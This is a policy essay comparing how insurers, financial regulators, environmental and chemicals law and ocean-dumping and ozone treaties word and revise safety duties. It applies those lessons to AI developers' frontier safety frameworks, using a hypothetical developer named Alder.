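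Changing the standard a week before it applied made it look as though Anthropic had fitted the promise to the security it already had. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because some staff have to work with the weights and it is very hard to stop all of them from misusing that access. If the company could not meet the original standard, publishing a narrower one was better than quietly breaking its promise. But it could have admitted this months earlier, or kept the standard and published an exception with an end date.

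The current policy, version 3.4, takes another approach to insiders. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research in key fields, developers should be able to show that even malicious staff with the highest access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet this recommendation unilaterally. Its plan includes logging critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

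That distinction dates from February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a much broader promise to keep the risks from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The argument may be right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, and it had not settled how much business it would give up to keep that promise.

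### Does breadth invite withdrawal?

In each of the three completed cycles in the insurance record, insurers narrowed their wording once they understood what it might cost them. Cyber cover survived best because insurers could price it separately and limit the losses that might bankrupt them.

The broad wording still benefited customers. Insurers have paid or reserved about $142 billion for asbestos and pollution, and a more careful drafter in 1960 would probably have promised much less. Customers kept their coverage because insurers could not take back policies they had already sold. Developers can withdraw their broad promises, so the public may lose them just as they start to matter.

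Developers can abandon narrow promises too. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework even though it had been a named category with its own thresholds. Anthropic had specifically listed employees as a threat, so its change was not a response to an unforeseen harm. A developer is likely to abandon any promise, broad or narrow, if it takes effect before the developer has a practical way to keep it and nobody else can enforce it.

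A drafter could borrow from occurrence policies to make withdrawal harder. Alder could promise that the safety policy in force when it begins training a model will apply to that model for as long as anyone uses it. Later versions could add safeguards for that model but not remove them, so a new exclusion would affect only new models. Alder would sometimes be stuck with a safeguard that proves useless, so it might want a way to drop one with an outsider's consent. It could also limit its obligations for harms it hasn't named, as insurers do with policy limits. For example, it could promise to hold back a release for 60 days while it investigates an unexpected danger, which has a cost it can estimate in advance, unlike a promise to wait until the danger is gone.

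## Principles and required outcomes in place of lists

A drafter can also state the result that matters instead of naming harms. Alder could promise to "take reasonable care that its models do not seriously hurt people". This is a principle, a general aim that someone applies case by case. Like a catch-all clause, it leaves the list of harms open, but it also leaves open which measures Alder must take. It would cover delusions, disabled insulin pumps and harms nobody has thought of yet, but it gives Alder's engineers little idea of what to do about any of them.

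### When a rule is worth writing

Lawyers usually contrast rules with standards, and a principle is a very general standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, gets its content before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver went too fast. Both rules and standards can be simple or complicated.

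Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it. In simplified form, a rule is worth drafting when:

> number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of drafting the rule

Suppose criminals often use Alder's model to write fraudulent emails, and Alder has to decide 10,000 times a year whether to close an account. A detailed rule costs $500,000 more to draft than a ban on "seriously harmful use", but saves $200 of staff time per decision. The saving is $2 million in the first year, so Alder should write the detailed rule.

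For a harm that will happen at most once, such as thousands of trading agents all selling at the same moment, a rule might save $50,000 in meetings and legal advice but would cost $500,000 to draft. On these figures, Alder should rely on the standard.

But this leaves out the people who get hurt while Alder works out what its standard means. If that takes eight weeks and investors lose $100,000 a week, a rule would have saved another $800,000. That brings the total saving to $850,000, well above the $500,000 cost of drafting the rule. However, Alder would have had to pick this harm in advance. If it can imagine 40 equally unlikely harms and two of them will happen, writing 40 rules costs $20 million and saves $1.7 million.

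The 40 rules would pay for themselves only if each delay cost nearly $10 million. That is a lot for an ordinary business but tiny next to the disasters that frontier safety frameworks address, so a long list of rules that mostly go unused could still be a good investment for an AI developer. A principle would apply to a forty-first harm that the list did not cover, but the damage would then depend on how quickly someone decided what the principle required.

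Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard that becomes clear only after the event may therefore do less to prevent the first case than its breadth suggests.

### The trades that no rule foresaw

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British banks and insurers until 2013, tried principles on a large scale. Its handbook began with eleven one-sentence Principles for Businesses, followed by several thousand pages of detailed rules. Principle 6, for example, required firms to treat customers fairly.

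*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes a case in which the Principles covered conduct that no rule prohibited, because nobody had imagined it. Five Citigroup traders in London wrote a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on many European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days and forced at least one to close. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up its £9.96 million profit for breaching two Principles, on taking due care and on managing risk.

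This is good evidence that a principle can cover a new harm, at least when a regulator has the power to punish and the conduct looks bad to almost everyone. The FSA originally said it would not punish firms for breaching a Principle alone, but by 2007–08, 44% of its enforcement actions were based only on Principles, up from 30% the year before.

### The pull back towards detail

Black distinguishes what a rulebook looks like from how a regulator behaves. A regulator can apply written principles as rigidly as a checklist, or apply detailed rules according to their purpose. Principles seem to gradually turn into checklists for several reasons, which Black describes as paradoxes.

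Regulators develop fixed readings of vague words. The rules of London's junior stock market did not specify what share of a company the public must be able to buy, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Insiders knew this, so the vague wording could be worse than a published number for newcomers who did not.

Firms also ask for detail, because they bear the risk of guessing wrong. The FSA explained "treating customers fairly" through six outcomes, case studies, examples of good and poor practice, and many speeches, which compliance staff searched for hints. Consultants sold similar compliance systems to many firms. Although firms were free to choose their own methods, many probably chose similar ones.

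Enforcement can also undermine principles. If a regulator never punishes a breach, firms stop taking the principle seriously. If it punishes every mistaken reading, they demand precise rules for their own protection. Black thinks regulators should negotiate first and increase the penalties for firms that still fail to comply. This requires some trust on both sides. Principles can help build trust, but Black argues that they don't work without some to start with.

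Drafters shouldn't necessarily resist this drift. Once the FSA had dealt with a type of case a few times, writing the answer down would make sense by Kaplow's calculation. But everyone may come to treat the written answers as complete, and then the principle stops covering anything new.

### Payment protection insurance

British banks made that argument in court. They had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance (PPI), which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. Many buyers later found that they could never have claimed, or that they had bought the insurance without knowing it.

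In 2010, the FSA told firms to judge complaints about past PPI sales against its Principles as well as its detailed sales rules. The British Bankers Association challenged this, arguing that the FSA and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, had exceeded their powers by using high-level principles to set sales standards, according to Insurance Age's *Banks lose PPI legal challenge*. The banks had a plausible case, because the FSA had written specific rules for these sales and customers could not sue a firm for breaching a Principle. The banks also complained that the authorities were applying new rules to old sales, Retail Banker International reported.

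Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge on every ground in the High Court's *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). He held that the Principles could require more than the specific rules did, so a bank could owe compensation for an unfair sale even if it had followed those rules. In May, New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported that the banks had decided not to appeal.

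Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the expected cost of the FSA's measures at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. By December 2019, firms had paid £38.3 billion (FCA, *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*), about twelve times the top of that range. Customers made more than 32.4 million complaints.

The ruling didn't cause all of this. Many sales had broken the detailed rules too, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court gave customers another argument in *Plevin v Paragon*. Paragon had arranged a policy without telling the customer that 71.8% of the price was commission. The FSA's detailed rules didn't require it to disclose this, but the court applied a broader standard in consumer credit law and held that hiding so large a commission made the lending relationship "unfair".

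The Principles did much less to prevent the harm. They had applied to PPI sales since 2005, yet banks kept selling bad policies for years. The banks' complaint about hindsight also has some force, since a firm that followed every specific rule might reasonably have thought it was safe. A drafter can at least give fair warning, for example by stating in Alder's policy that following the specific measures does not by itself satisfy the general duty.

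### Light touch

The case against principles comes mainly from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The UK's Financial Services Authority advertised its approach as principles-based while politicians promoted London as a lightly regulated place to do business. In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on short-term borrowing.

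*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was meant to be "close and continuous" but was remote and occasional. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that supervisors had checked whether banks had proper procedures and left managers to make sensible decisions. Politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

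Black replies that the FSA may not have been principles-based enough. In retail finance, it used the single principle of fair treatment to examine products from design to after-sales service, and made firms send in mystery shoppers. It never supervised the soundness of large banks in this way. Black adds that detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either.

The FSA's response to the crisis supports this reply. It kept all eleven Principles but changed how it supervised firms, adding 30% more supervisory staff and interviewing people seeking senior posts at banks. It rejected 25 of the 332 applicants it interviewed between October 2008 and January 2010. But poor supervision probably doesn't explain everything. A principle needs more supervision than a rule does because someone has to judge each firm's interpretation, and a regulator under political pressure can quietly stop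 asking hard questions, whereas a failure to enforce a numerical limit is harder to hide.

### Best available techniques

Environmental law can keep a general duty up to date without leaving its meaning entirely to the firm. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large industrial sites to meet standards based on the "best available techniques", meaning those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole, among the techniques the industry can use on a realistic scale and at a viable cost.

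The Commission specifies what these words require one industry at a time. Governments, companies and environmental groups compare data from real plants, and the Commission publishes conclusions that usually include a range of achievable emissions. National authorities then have four years to update permits and make sure sites comply. When better filters become common, the duty gets stricter without anyone amending the directive.

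This duty also became more detailed over time. Under a 1996 directive, the technical documents were only guidance, and many authorities allowed higher emissions than the documents supported. The 2010 directive made the documents' emission ranges binding, with exceptions where the cost would be disproportionate.

The former Ilva steelworks in Taranto, in southern Italy, shows that such duties can cover pollutants missing from the original permit, but can work slowly. Over more than a decade, the Italian government repeatedly postponed the deadlines for measures to reduce the plant's pollution, and residents sued. In June 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when authorities review a permit, they must consider every harmful pollutant the plant emits, including those they did not assess when they first granted it. It also ruled that a plant posing a serious danger to health must suspend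 operations instead of getting more time.

An AI developer could promise to match the best safeguards that any developer uses, and the promise would become stricter as those safeguards improved. The promise would help little where no developer has good safeguards yet, as with loss of control.

### The general duty clause

The US Clean Air Act has a duty that depends even less on lists. In 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress told the EPA to list substances that could cause similar disasters and to write accident-prevention rules for sites that hold large amounts of them. It also added a general duty clause, section 112(r)(1), which covers the listed substances "or any other extremely hazardous substance", in any quantity. The clause requires whoever runs a site to identify the hazards of an accidental release, design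 and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release that occurs.

The Act doesn't define "extremely hazardous". The EPA looks at whether brief exposure to a release could kill or injure people, and it often uses industry codes to show what a careful operator would have done. It has regularly used the clause against cold-storage sites with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, the threshold for the detailed rules.

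The clause has been less effective at preventing accidents at sites that regulators were not monitoring. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The EPA's list did not include ammonium nitrate. The general duty could still have applied, but no inspector had used the clause to make the depot store the chemical safely.

Penalties can also be small next to the damage. A 2019 explosion destroyed part of a Philadelphia refinery and released more than 5,000 pounds of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The EPA alleged that the owner had failed to assess the danger from a corroded pipe. In 2024, the owner agreed to pay $4.2 million, which the agency described as the largest penalty for a refinery under the general duty clause. The clause gave the EPA a case against the owner, but an inspection schedule for old pipes would have been more useful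 before the explosion.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Among AI developers, Anthropic has moved furthest from lists towards principles. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, attached specific safeguards to levels of AI capability. In October 2024, according to the policy's changelog, the company replaced detailed safeguards for its ASL-3 level with broader standards and criteria for meeting them. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new risks, and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold.

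Version 3.0, in February 2026, extended this approach to the safeguards for future models. Anthropic says "a specific list of controls is overly rigid" for this purpose, so it instead states what a developer should have to argue. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it normally or steal its weights. Anthropic expects this to require safeguards that are hard to get around and precautions against theft, but a developer could make the argument in another way.

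Replacing lists with principles and required outcomes helps when a new harm appears. Suppose a list requires a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and someone finds a trick that defeats every such filter. A developer with the filter installed still complies with the list, but it no longer has a strong argument that it prevents the harm.

Requiring a developer to argue that risk is low also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, if anyone holds the developer to the wording. This matters because the evidence is often unclear. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long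 that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Under these conditions, a duty that starts only when a model has definitely crossed a threshold might never start.

Anthropic still lists specific protections for its current models, such as filters, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses, and promises not to weaken them. This fits Kaplow's account fairly well, because Anthropic has used these controls since May 2025 and knows roughly what they should contain, whereas a list for much more capable models would be largely guesswork.

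Having to make a strong argument does little to constrain a company that also decides whether the argument is strong. Outsiders can check whether a company has installed a filter much more easily than they can show that its reasoning is inadequate, particularly when some of the evidence is secret. People who have spent months building a model may also find the case for releasing it more convincing than others would. Anthropic presents strong arguments mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow it if its competitors don't.

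Anthropic accepts part of this objection. Its policy says developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

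A list would not fully solve the problem, because the company that writes it also interprets it and can change it, as Anthropic did with its promise about insiders. Still, breaches of a list are easier to notice than breaches of a principle. The PPI case suggests that a principle's effect depends heavily on who judges compliance. The banks presumably thought their sales were fair enough, and Principle 6 became expensive for them only when an ombudsman and a court could disagree.

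### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments start regulating frontier AI by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as making their systems safe and secure. They recommended that regulators closely oversee how developers comply and urgently hire people who can do this. As safety practices mature, they wrote, regulators should probably turn more of the principles into specific rules, such as requiring tests for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

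Their reasons are close to Kaplow's. Nobody yet understands the risks well, they change quickly, and many safety practices are new, so a detailed rule written today could soon be out of date or encourage box-ticking. They also assume developers are best placed to invent better practices. They accept that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, and they think the right level of detail can vary by requirement.

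The FSA's record supports their insistence on oversight. Principles without capable supervisors would probably repeat what happened at Northern Rock, with an even larger gap in knowledge between the regulator and the firms. The proposal is therefore risky if a government adopts the principles immediately but hires supervisors later.

Anthropic has since moved in the opposite direction, from listed safeguards to general arguments. It says it made this change because no one can specify much about future models, and it hopes its industry recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time". So it seems to agree with Schuett and colleagues that principles should come before specific rules, and to have decided that it wrote some of its own rules too early.

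The EU has come closer to following their plan. The AI Act's duty on systemic risks is very general, and the code of practice adds detail that the Commission can update more easily than the law. The Commission has had little time since August 2026 to show how it will treat a developer that follows every measure in the code and still misses a serious new risk.

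## Prohibiting whatever has not been shown to be safe

Under a principle, a company can go ahead until somebody decides that it has done wrong. A reversed presumption forbids an activity until someone lists it or shows that it is safe, so silence in the text means no. Alder could adopt one like this:

> Alder will offer its models only for the uses listed in the annex, which are chat, translation and writing code. Any other use needs approval from Alder's safety committee, which must first find that serious harm is unlikely.

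A reversed presumption is good at covering new activities, but it misses new harms from activities that are already allowed. Suppose a customer wants to run thousands of copies of Alder's model to trade shares. Trading isn't in the annex, so the customer has to wait, even if nobody at Alder has ever thought about market crashes. But the policy does nothing about delusions, because they arise in chat, which Alder already allows.

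### From banned materials to permitted ones

Governments have regulated dumping at sea under both presumptions. The 1972 London Convention banned the dumping of listed materials, including mercury, persistent plastics and high-level radioactive waste. Materials on a second list needed a special permit, and everything else needed only a general permit. Redgwell (2025), in *Technological Change and the Law of the Sea*, calls this approach "permitted unless prohibited".

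In 1996, governments agreed on a Protocol that reversed the presumption and replaces the Convention for states that join it. Article 4 requires states to prohibit the dumping of "any wastes or other matter" except those listed in Annex 1 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution*, 2016). The annex originally had seven entries, including dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships. Because a newly invented chemical would not be on the list, dumping its residue is already illegal.

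Being listed in Annex 1 only makes a material eligible for a permit. States must refuse the permit if there is a reasonable way to reuse, recycle or treat the waste, or if nobody knows enough about it to assess its effects. Each state also keeps an "action list" of toxic substances, with an upper limit for each and sometimes a lower one. Waste above the upper limit can't go into the sea untreated, waste below the lower limit is of little concern, and waste in between needs closer study. This second check helps because a familiar material like harbour mud may contain a new pollutant.

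### Carbon dioxide under the seabed

The Protocol came into force in March 2006 and soon hindered a method that many governments wanted to use to keep carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. Engineers can capture the gas from a power station and inject it into rock deep below the seabed. But the Protocol treats storing waste in the seabed from a ship or platform as dumping, and carbon dioxide wasn't in Annex 1.

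The limits of this accidental ban made little environmental sense. The Protocol doesn't apply to storage sites that operators can reach only from land, or to waste from processing offshore oil and gas. Since 1996, Norway had been removing carbon dioxide from natural gas at its Sleipner field and injecting it under the North Sea. It could arguably continue, while a nearby platform could not have stored carbon dioxide from a coal plant.

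The members added carbon dioxide to Annex 1 on 2 November 2006, and the change took effect on 10 February 2007, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. They allowed only storage in rock beneath the seabed. The injected stream must consist overwhelmingly of carbon dioxide, and nobody may add other waste to get rid of it. Pumping carbon dioxide into the water itself remains illegal. The presumption therefore held up storage for less than a year and gave governments a chance to set conditions before a large industry existed, which makes this probably the best example in favor of such a presumption.

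The change was quick partly because it affected only an annex. Annex changes need a two-thirds vote and bind every member after 100 days, except those that object. A change to one of the Protocol's articles takes effect only after two-thirds of the members formally accept it, which can require approval by dozens of parliaments.

The slower procedure has held up exports of carbon dioxide. Article 6 bans exporting waste for dumping, so a country without suitable rock couldn't send its carbon dioxide to Norway. The members adopted an exception in 2009, but it can't take effect until 37 of the 55 members accept it. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted 15 acceptances. Japan became the sixteenth member to accept that December, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*),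 so the exception is still not in force.

In 2019, the members worked around this by agreeing to let willing states apply the exception provisionally. By November 2025, twelve states had declared that they would, and Norway's Northern Lights project, which stores carbon dioxide from other countries, had started operating.

### Iron in the ocean

In 2007, an American company called Planktos planned to scatter iron in the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. The iron would feed plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and Planktos would sell carbon credits.

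The Protocol didn't ban this automatically, even though it bans dumping anything it doesn't list. Placing matter in the sea "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof" doesn't count as dumping unless it is contrary to the treaty's aims, and the Convention has a similar exception. Planktos wasn't throwing the iron away, so someone had to decide whether fertilising the ocean was contrary to those aims. A reversed presumption covers only activities that fit its definition of what is forbidden, and people can argue about that definition as much as about a list of harms.

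The members of both treaties resolved in 2008 that their rules covered ocean fertilisation and that states should allow it only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they added a procedure for assessing experiments, which requires less information for small ones. Neither decision was legally binding. In 2012, a company put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the sea off western Canada, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

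The Protocol's members adopted a binding amendment in 2013, but it is not in force. It needs 37 acceptances, and Dixon counted nine in November 2025. Canada had not accepted it by then.

Even if it comes into force, the amendment will not automatically forbid new techniques. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) quotes the central sentence, which bans placing matter in the sea for geoengineering activities "listed in annex 4" unless the listing allows a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed, so the amendment does not restrict any other technique. IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a web page from the UN agency that hosts the treaties, describes the amendment as prohibiting all marine geoengineering except what is in the annex, but the wording supports Columbia's reading. Governments returned to listing what is prohibited in the same treaty that made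 the reversed presumption famous.

They may have to keep extending it. Companies and researchers are now interested in adding ground alkaline rock to seawater, sinking seaweed, making the sea surface more reflective and spraying salt to brighten clouds. The members have discussed listing these techniques, but in 2024 Britain objected that amending an amendment that wasn't yet in force would cause confusion and could discourage states from accepting it. The Netherlands saw no problem. Redgwell notes that cloud brightening may not fit the treaty at all, because the salt goes into the air.

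Columbia Law School also describes a drawback of the precautionary approach. At earlier meetings, some members had suggested considering only the risks of these techniques. In 2024, Germany asked for the benefits to be considered too, and France and Greenpeace's observer supported the request. If adding rock to the sea safely slowed climate change, forbidding it would harm both the sea and people on land. The rules for fertilisation research also exclude experiments that bring any financial gain. There are good reasons to distrust a company's research on the safety of its own product, but this restriction may also remove funding for studies that could show whether the technique is safe.

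### New chemicals in the United States

American chemicals law shows what happens when a legislature reverses the presumption for a whole industry. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical, and the EPA could extend this to 180 days. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could start production.

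Companies had to submit the safety data they already had but didn't have to run any tests, and only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. To demand tests, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is difficult without tests, so a company that knew little about its product was fairly well protected from having to test it.

In June 2016, Congress amended the Act to require an affirmative finding from the EPA before production starts. If the agency finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may go ahead. If it lacks the information to decide, or thinks the chemical may present such a risk, it must issue an order, which can allow limited production while the company does tests. If it finds that the risk is unreasonable, it must restrict or ban the chemical. The 90-day deadline still exists, but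 if the EPA misses it, the agency only has to refund the company's fee, and the company must keep waiting.

The new rule applied immediately, even to chemicals already under review. By January 2017 the EPA had about 600 cases waiting, roughly twice the usual number. In August it announced that it had cleared the backlog, but the delays continued. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. The auditors blamed poor workforce planning, while the EPA also complained about incomplete applications. Under a reversed presumption, an understaffed regulator delays applicants instead of exposing the public to unreviewed risks. That may be fairer, but it also gives applicants a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

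The rules were much looser for chemicals already on the market. In 1976, Congress let about 62,000 of them, including PFOA, stay without a review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. A federal court struck down most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991 for failing this test, and the EPA hardly used the power again for decades.

The 2016 law removed the "least burdensome" requirement and obliged the EPA to keep at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation, normally for up to three years each. At that minimum rate, the EPA would need about 6,000 years to evaluate the roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use. Many don't need a full evaluation, but all can stay on sale in the meantime. So a new chemical has to wait for approval while an older and possibly worse competitor does not, and manufacturers complain about this with some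 justification.

The EU avoided part of this problem by making companies register old chemicals as well. REACH gave them until 2018 to submit data on any chemical they made or imported in quantities of a tonne or more a year, or stop selling it. But registering a chemical doesn't mean that regulators have approved it, and many companies submitted incomplete data.

### What silence means in AI frameworks

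Google DeepMind's framework permits whatever it does not specifically restrict. The company tests a model against capability levels in the risk areas it has named. A model that reaches none of these levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", so the company may continue developing it and release it. Google DeepMind reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

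This reasoning works only if the levels cover every route to severe harm. A model whose copies could crash a stock market might not reach any of them, and the framework would then class it as acceptable, much as an all-risks policy covers any cause of loss it doesn't exclude. The word "deemed" makes this worse because it settles the question regardless of the facts. The model would count as acceptable even if one of the company's own testers had noticed the danger.

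Google DeepMind promises to continue assessing whether severe risks may arise in other areas, and to update its approach "as appropriate". It could also hold a model back under its other safety policies. But the promise has no deadline, and the acceptance rule doesn't stop a release while the company is still investigating. The company could fix this by adding a short exception that withholds the "acceptable" label from any model for which it has found a possible severe risk and not finished assessing it.

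Once a model reaches a specified capability level, Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough before releasing it externally. In making that judgment, the company may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but it makes the test easier to pass when competitors are careless.

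Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself earlier in the process. From October 2024, its policy required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the company's Capability Thresholds. Under this requirement, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons.

However, the affirmative case was also limited to named thresholds, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automated AI research, with a separate checkpoint for autonomy. Anthropic's staff could have made an excellent case on every one of these and still released a model that drew its users into delusions. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards, but a danger already on the list would normally prompt that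 move. The company had reversed the presumption only for uncertainty about known harms.

A developer probably could not apply this rule in full, because nobody can show that a general-purpose model will cause no serious harm of any kind. A developer that promised to show this would either never release anything or turn the proof into a formality. The ocean Protocol works because it lists permitted materials, which is much easier than ruling out every possible harm. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a list of permitted uses, or of permitted powers such as spending money or running without supervision. The list would still be a weak safeguard if it included something as broad as "chat".

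### Shortening the wait

Suppose Alder gets 20 requests a year for uses outside its annex. A full review takes ten weeks, and each week that a request is delayed costs Alder and its customers $1 million, so reviewing every request costs $200 million a year. If the reviews prevent one $1 billion disaster every ten years, they save only $100 million a year, so Alder's board will soon want exemptions.

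Alder could instead screen every request for two weeks, at a cost of $40 million, and fully review the three that look most dangerous, for another $30 million. The $70 million total is less than the expected saving. But this works only if the disaster is among the three, and Alder has to choose them before it knows what the disaster is.

The EPA offers a 30-day review for chemicals that a company makes in small amounts, usually no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. It wrongly let about 600 PFAS through this way before deciding in December 2024 that new PFAS would no longer qualify. A small volume is a sensible sign of low risk for most chemicals, but not for ones that hardly break down, such as PFAS.

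Anthropic's current recommendations contain a more promising kind of tier. As soon as sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible, the developer should argue that its model won't commit it. This argument can be fairly simple at first and rest mostly on what the model is unable to do, but it has to become more thorough as the risk gets harder to rule out. The developer therefore starts work before anyone is sure there is a problem, and the first step takes little enough effort that the developer has little reason to avoid it.

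Provisional permission is another way to reduce the drawbacks of waiting. The EPA's orders let companies make a chemical under limits while they test it, and the 2008 resolution on ocean fertilisation allowed for research. Alder could let a customer run 50 trading agents with a small amount of money for three months and watch what they do. This would produce evidence that a complete ban would prevent. The trial might still miss the crash, because 50 agents with little money can't move a market. Alder would therefore need to raise the number in stages and get a new approval for each stage.

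## Scheduled review, expiry and renegotiation

Alder's annex of permitted uses may suit its models when the board approves it, but it will fit them less well every month after that. Lists of harms and thresholds also go out of date, so many drafters set a date on which someone must review the text. How much this achieves depends on what has to happen on that date and what happens by default if nobody acts.

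| Device | Wording Alder could use | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a duty to look | "The safety committee will review this policy every year." | The old text stays. Alder has broken only a promise to hold a meeting. |
| Review with a duty to decide | "By 1 March each year, the committee will publish a decision to keep or change each threshold, with reasons." | The old text stays, but anyone can see that a decision is missing. If the duty is a legal one, a court can order Alder to make it. |
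| Expiry unless renewed | "This policy ends on 31 December unless the board renews it." | The policy ends. |
| Renegotiation by vote | "Every four years, the developers that signed this policy will meet. Two-thirds of them may tighten it for all." | The old text stays until enough of them agree. |

Expiry can work for or against safety, depending on what expires. If Alder's policy expires and nobody renews it, Alder no longer has to meet the duties in it. But if Alder's permission to sell a model expires, Alder has to stop selling the model, which gives it a strong reason to get the review done on time. The EU approves pesticides for limited periods on this principle, though it doesn't always let an approval expire when a review is late. When regulators fell behind with their review of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022, the European Commission extended the approval by a year.

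### From eight chemicals to nearly a hundred

The best-known success of scheduled review is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet settled its cause. The negotiators agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s and to freeze halon use. Within a couple of years, it was clear that these limits were far too weak.

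The Montreal Protocol's negotiators allowed for the possibility that its controls would prove wrong. Article 6 requires members to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The panels report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and which substitutes are available and what they cost.

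Members can then change the treaty in two ways. One is an adjustment, which changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list. Members try to reach consensus, but if they can't, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. A member of the ocean dumping Protocol can opt out of a change to an annex by objecting, but a member of the Montreal Protocol can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

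To add a chemical to the Montreal Protocol, members need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At their 1990 meeting in London, they used an adjustment to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and an amendment to add twelve chemicals. Two years later, they brought the phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996 and added several more groups of chemicals.

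By the end of the decade the list had nearly a hundred entries. That growth is a little less impressive than it sounds, because members listed whole chemical families at once. HCFCs account for 40 entries and HBFCs for another 34. Industry hardly made HBFCs, and listing them was unusually far-sighted because it closed off a possible replacement for CFCs before anyone had built an industry around it.

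The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the ozone treaty to a different kind of harm, global warming. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These don't destroy ozone, but many of them trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs in 2009. India and other states objected for years, partly because they thought a treaty about ozone was the wrong place to deal with climate change. The amendment took effect in January 2019, ten years after the first proposal, and more than 160 members had ratified it by 2025. It covers 18 HFCs, and now that these are listed, members can use adjustments to tighten the timetable for cutting them.

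The treaty still doesn't control nitrous oxide, which probably now does more damage to the ozone layer than any other substance people emit. The members have known this since at least 2009. Most of it comes from farming, and no chemical company sells a convenient replacement for fertiliser. The scientific panels can report the problem every four years, but nothing obliges the members to add nitrous oxide to the list of controlled substances.

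An AI agreement could copy much of this. Developers could set dates for independent scientific reports, let a qualified majority tighten thresholds for everyone, and require each developer's consent only for new risk categories. They could also cover whole families of capabilities before anyone has built them.

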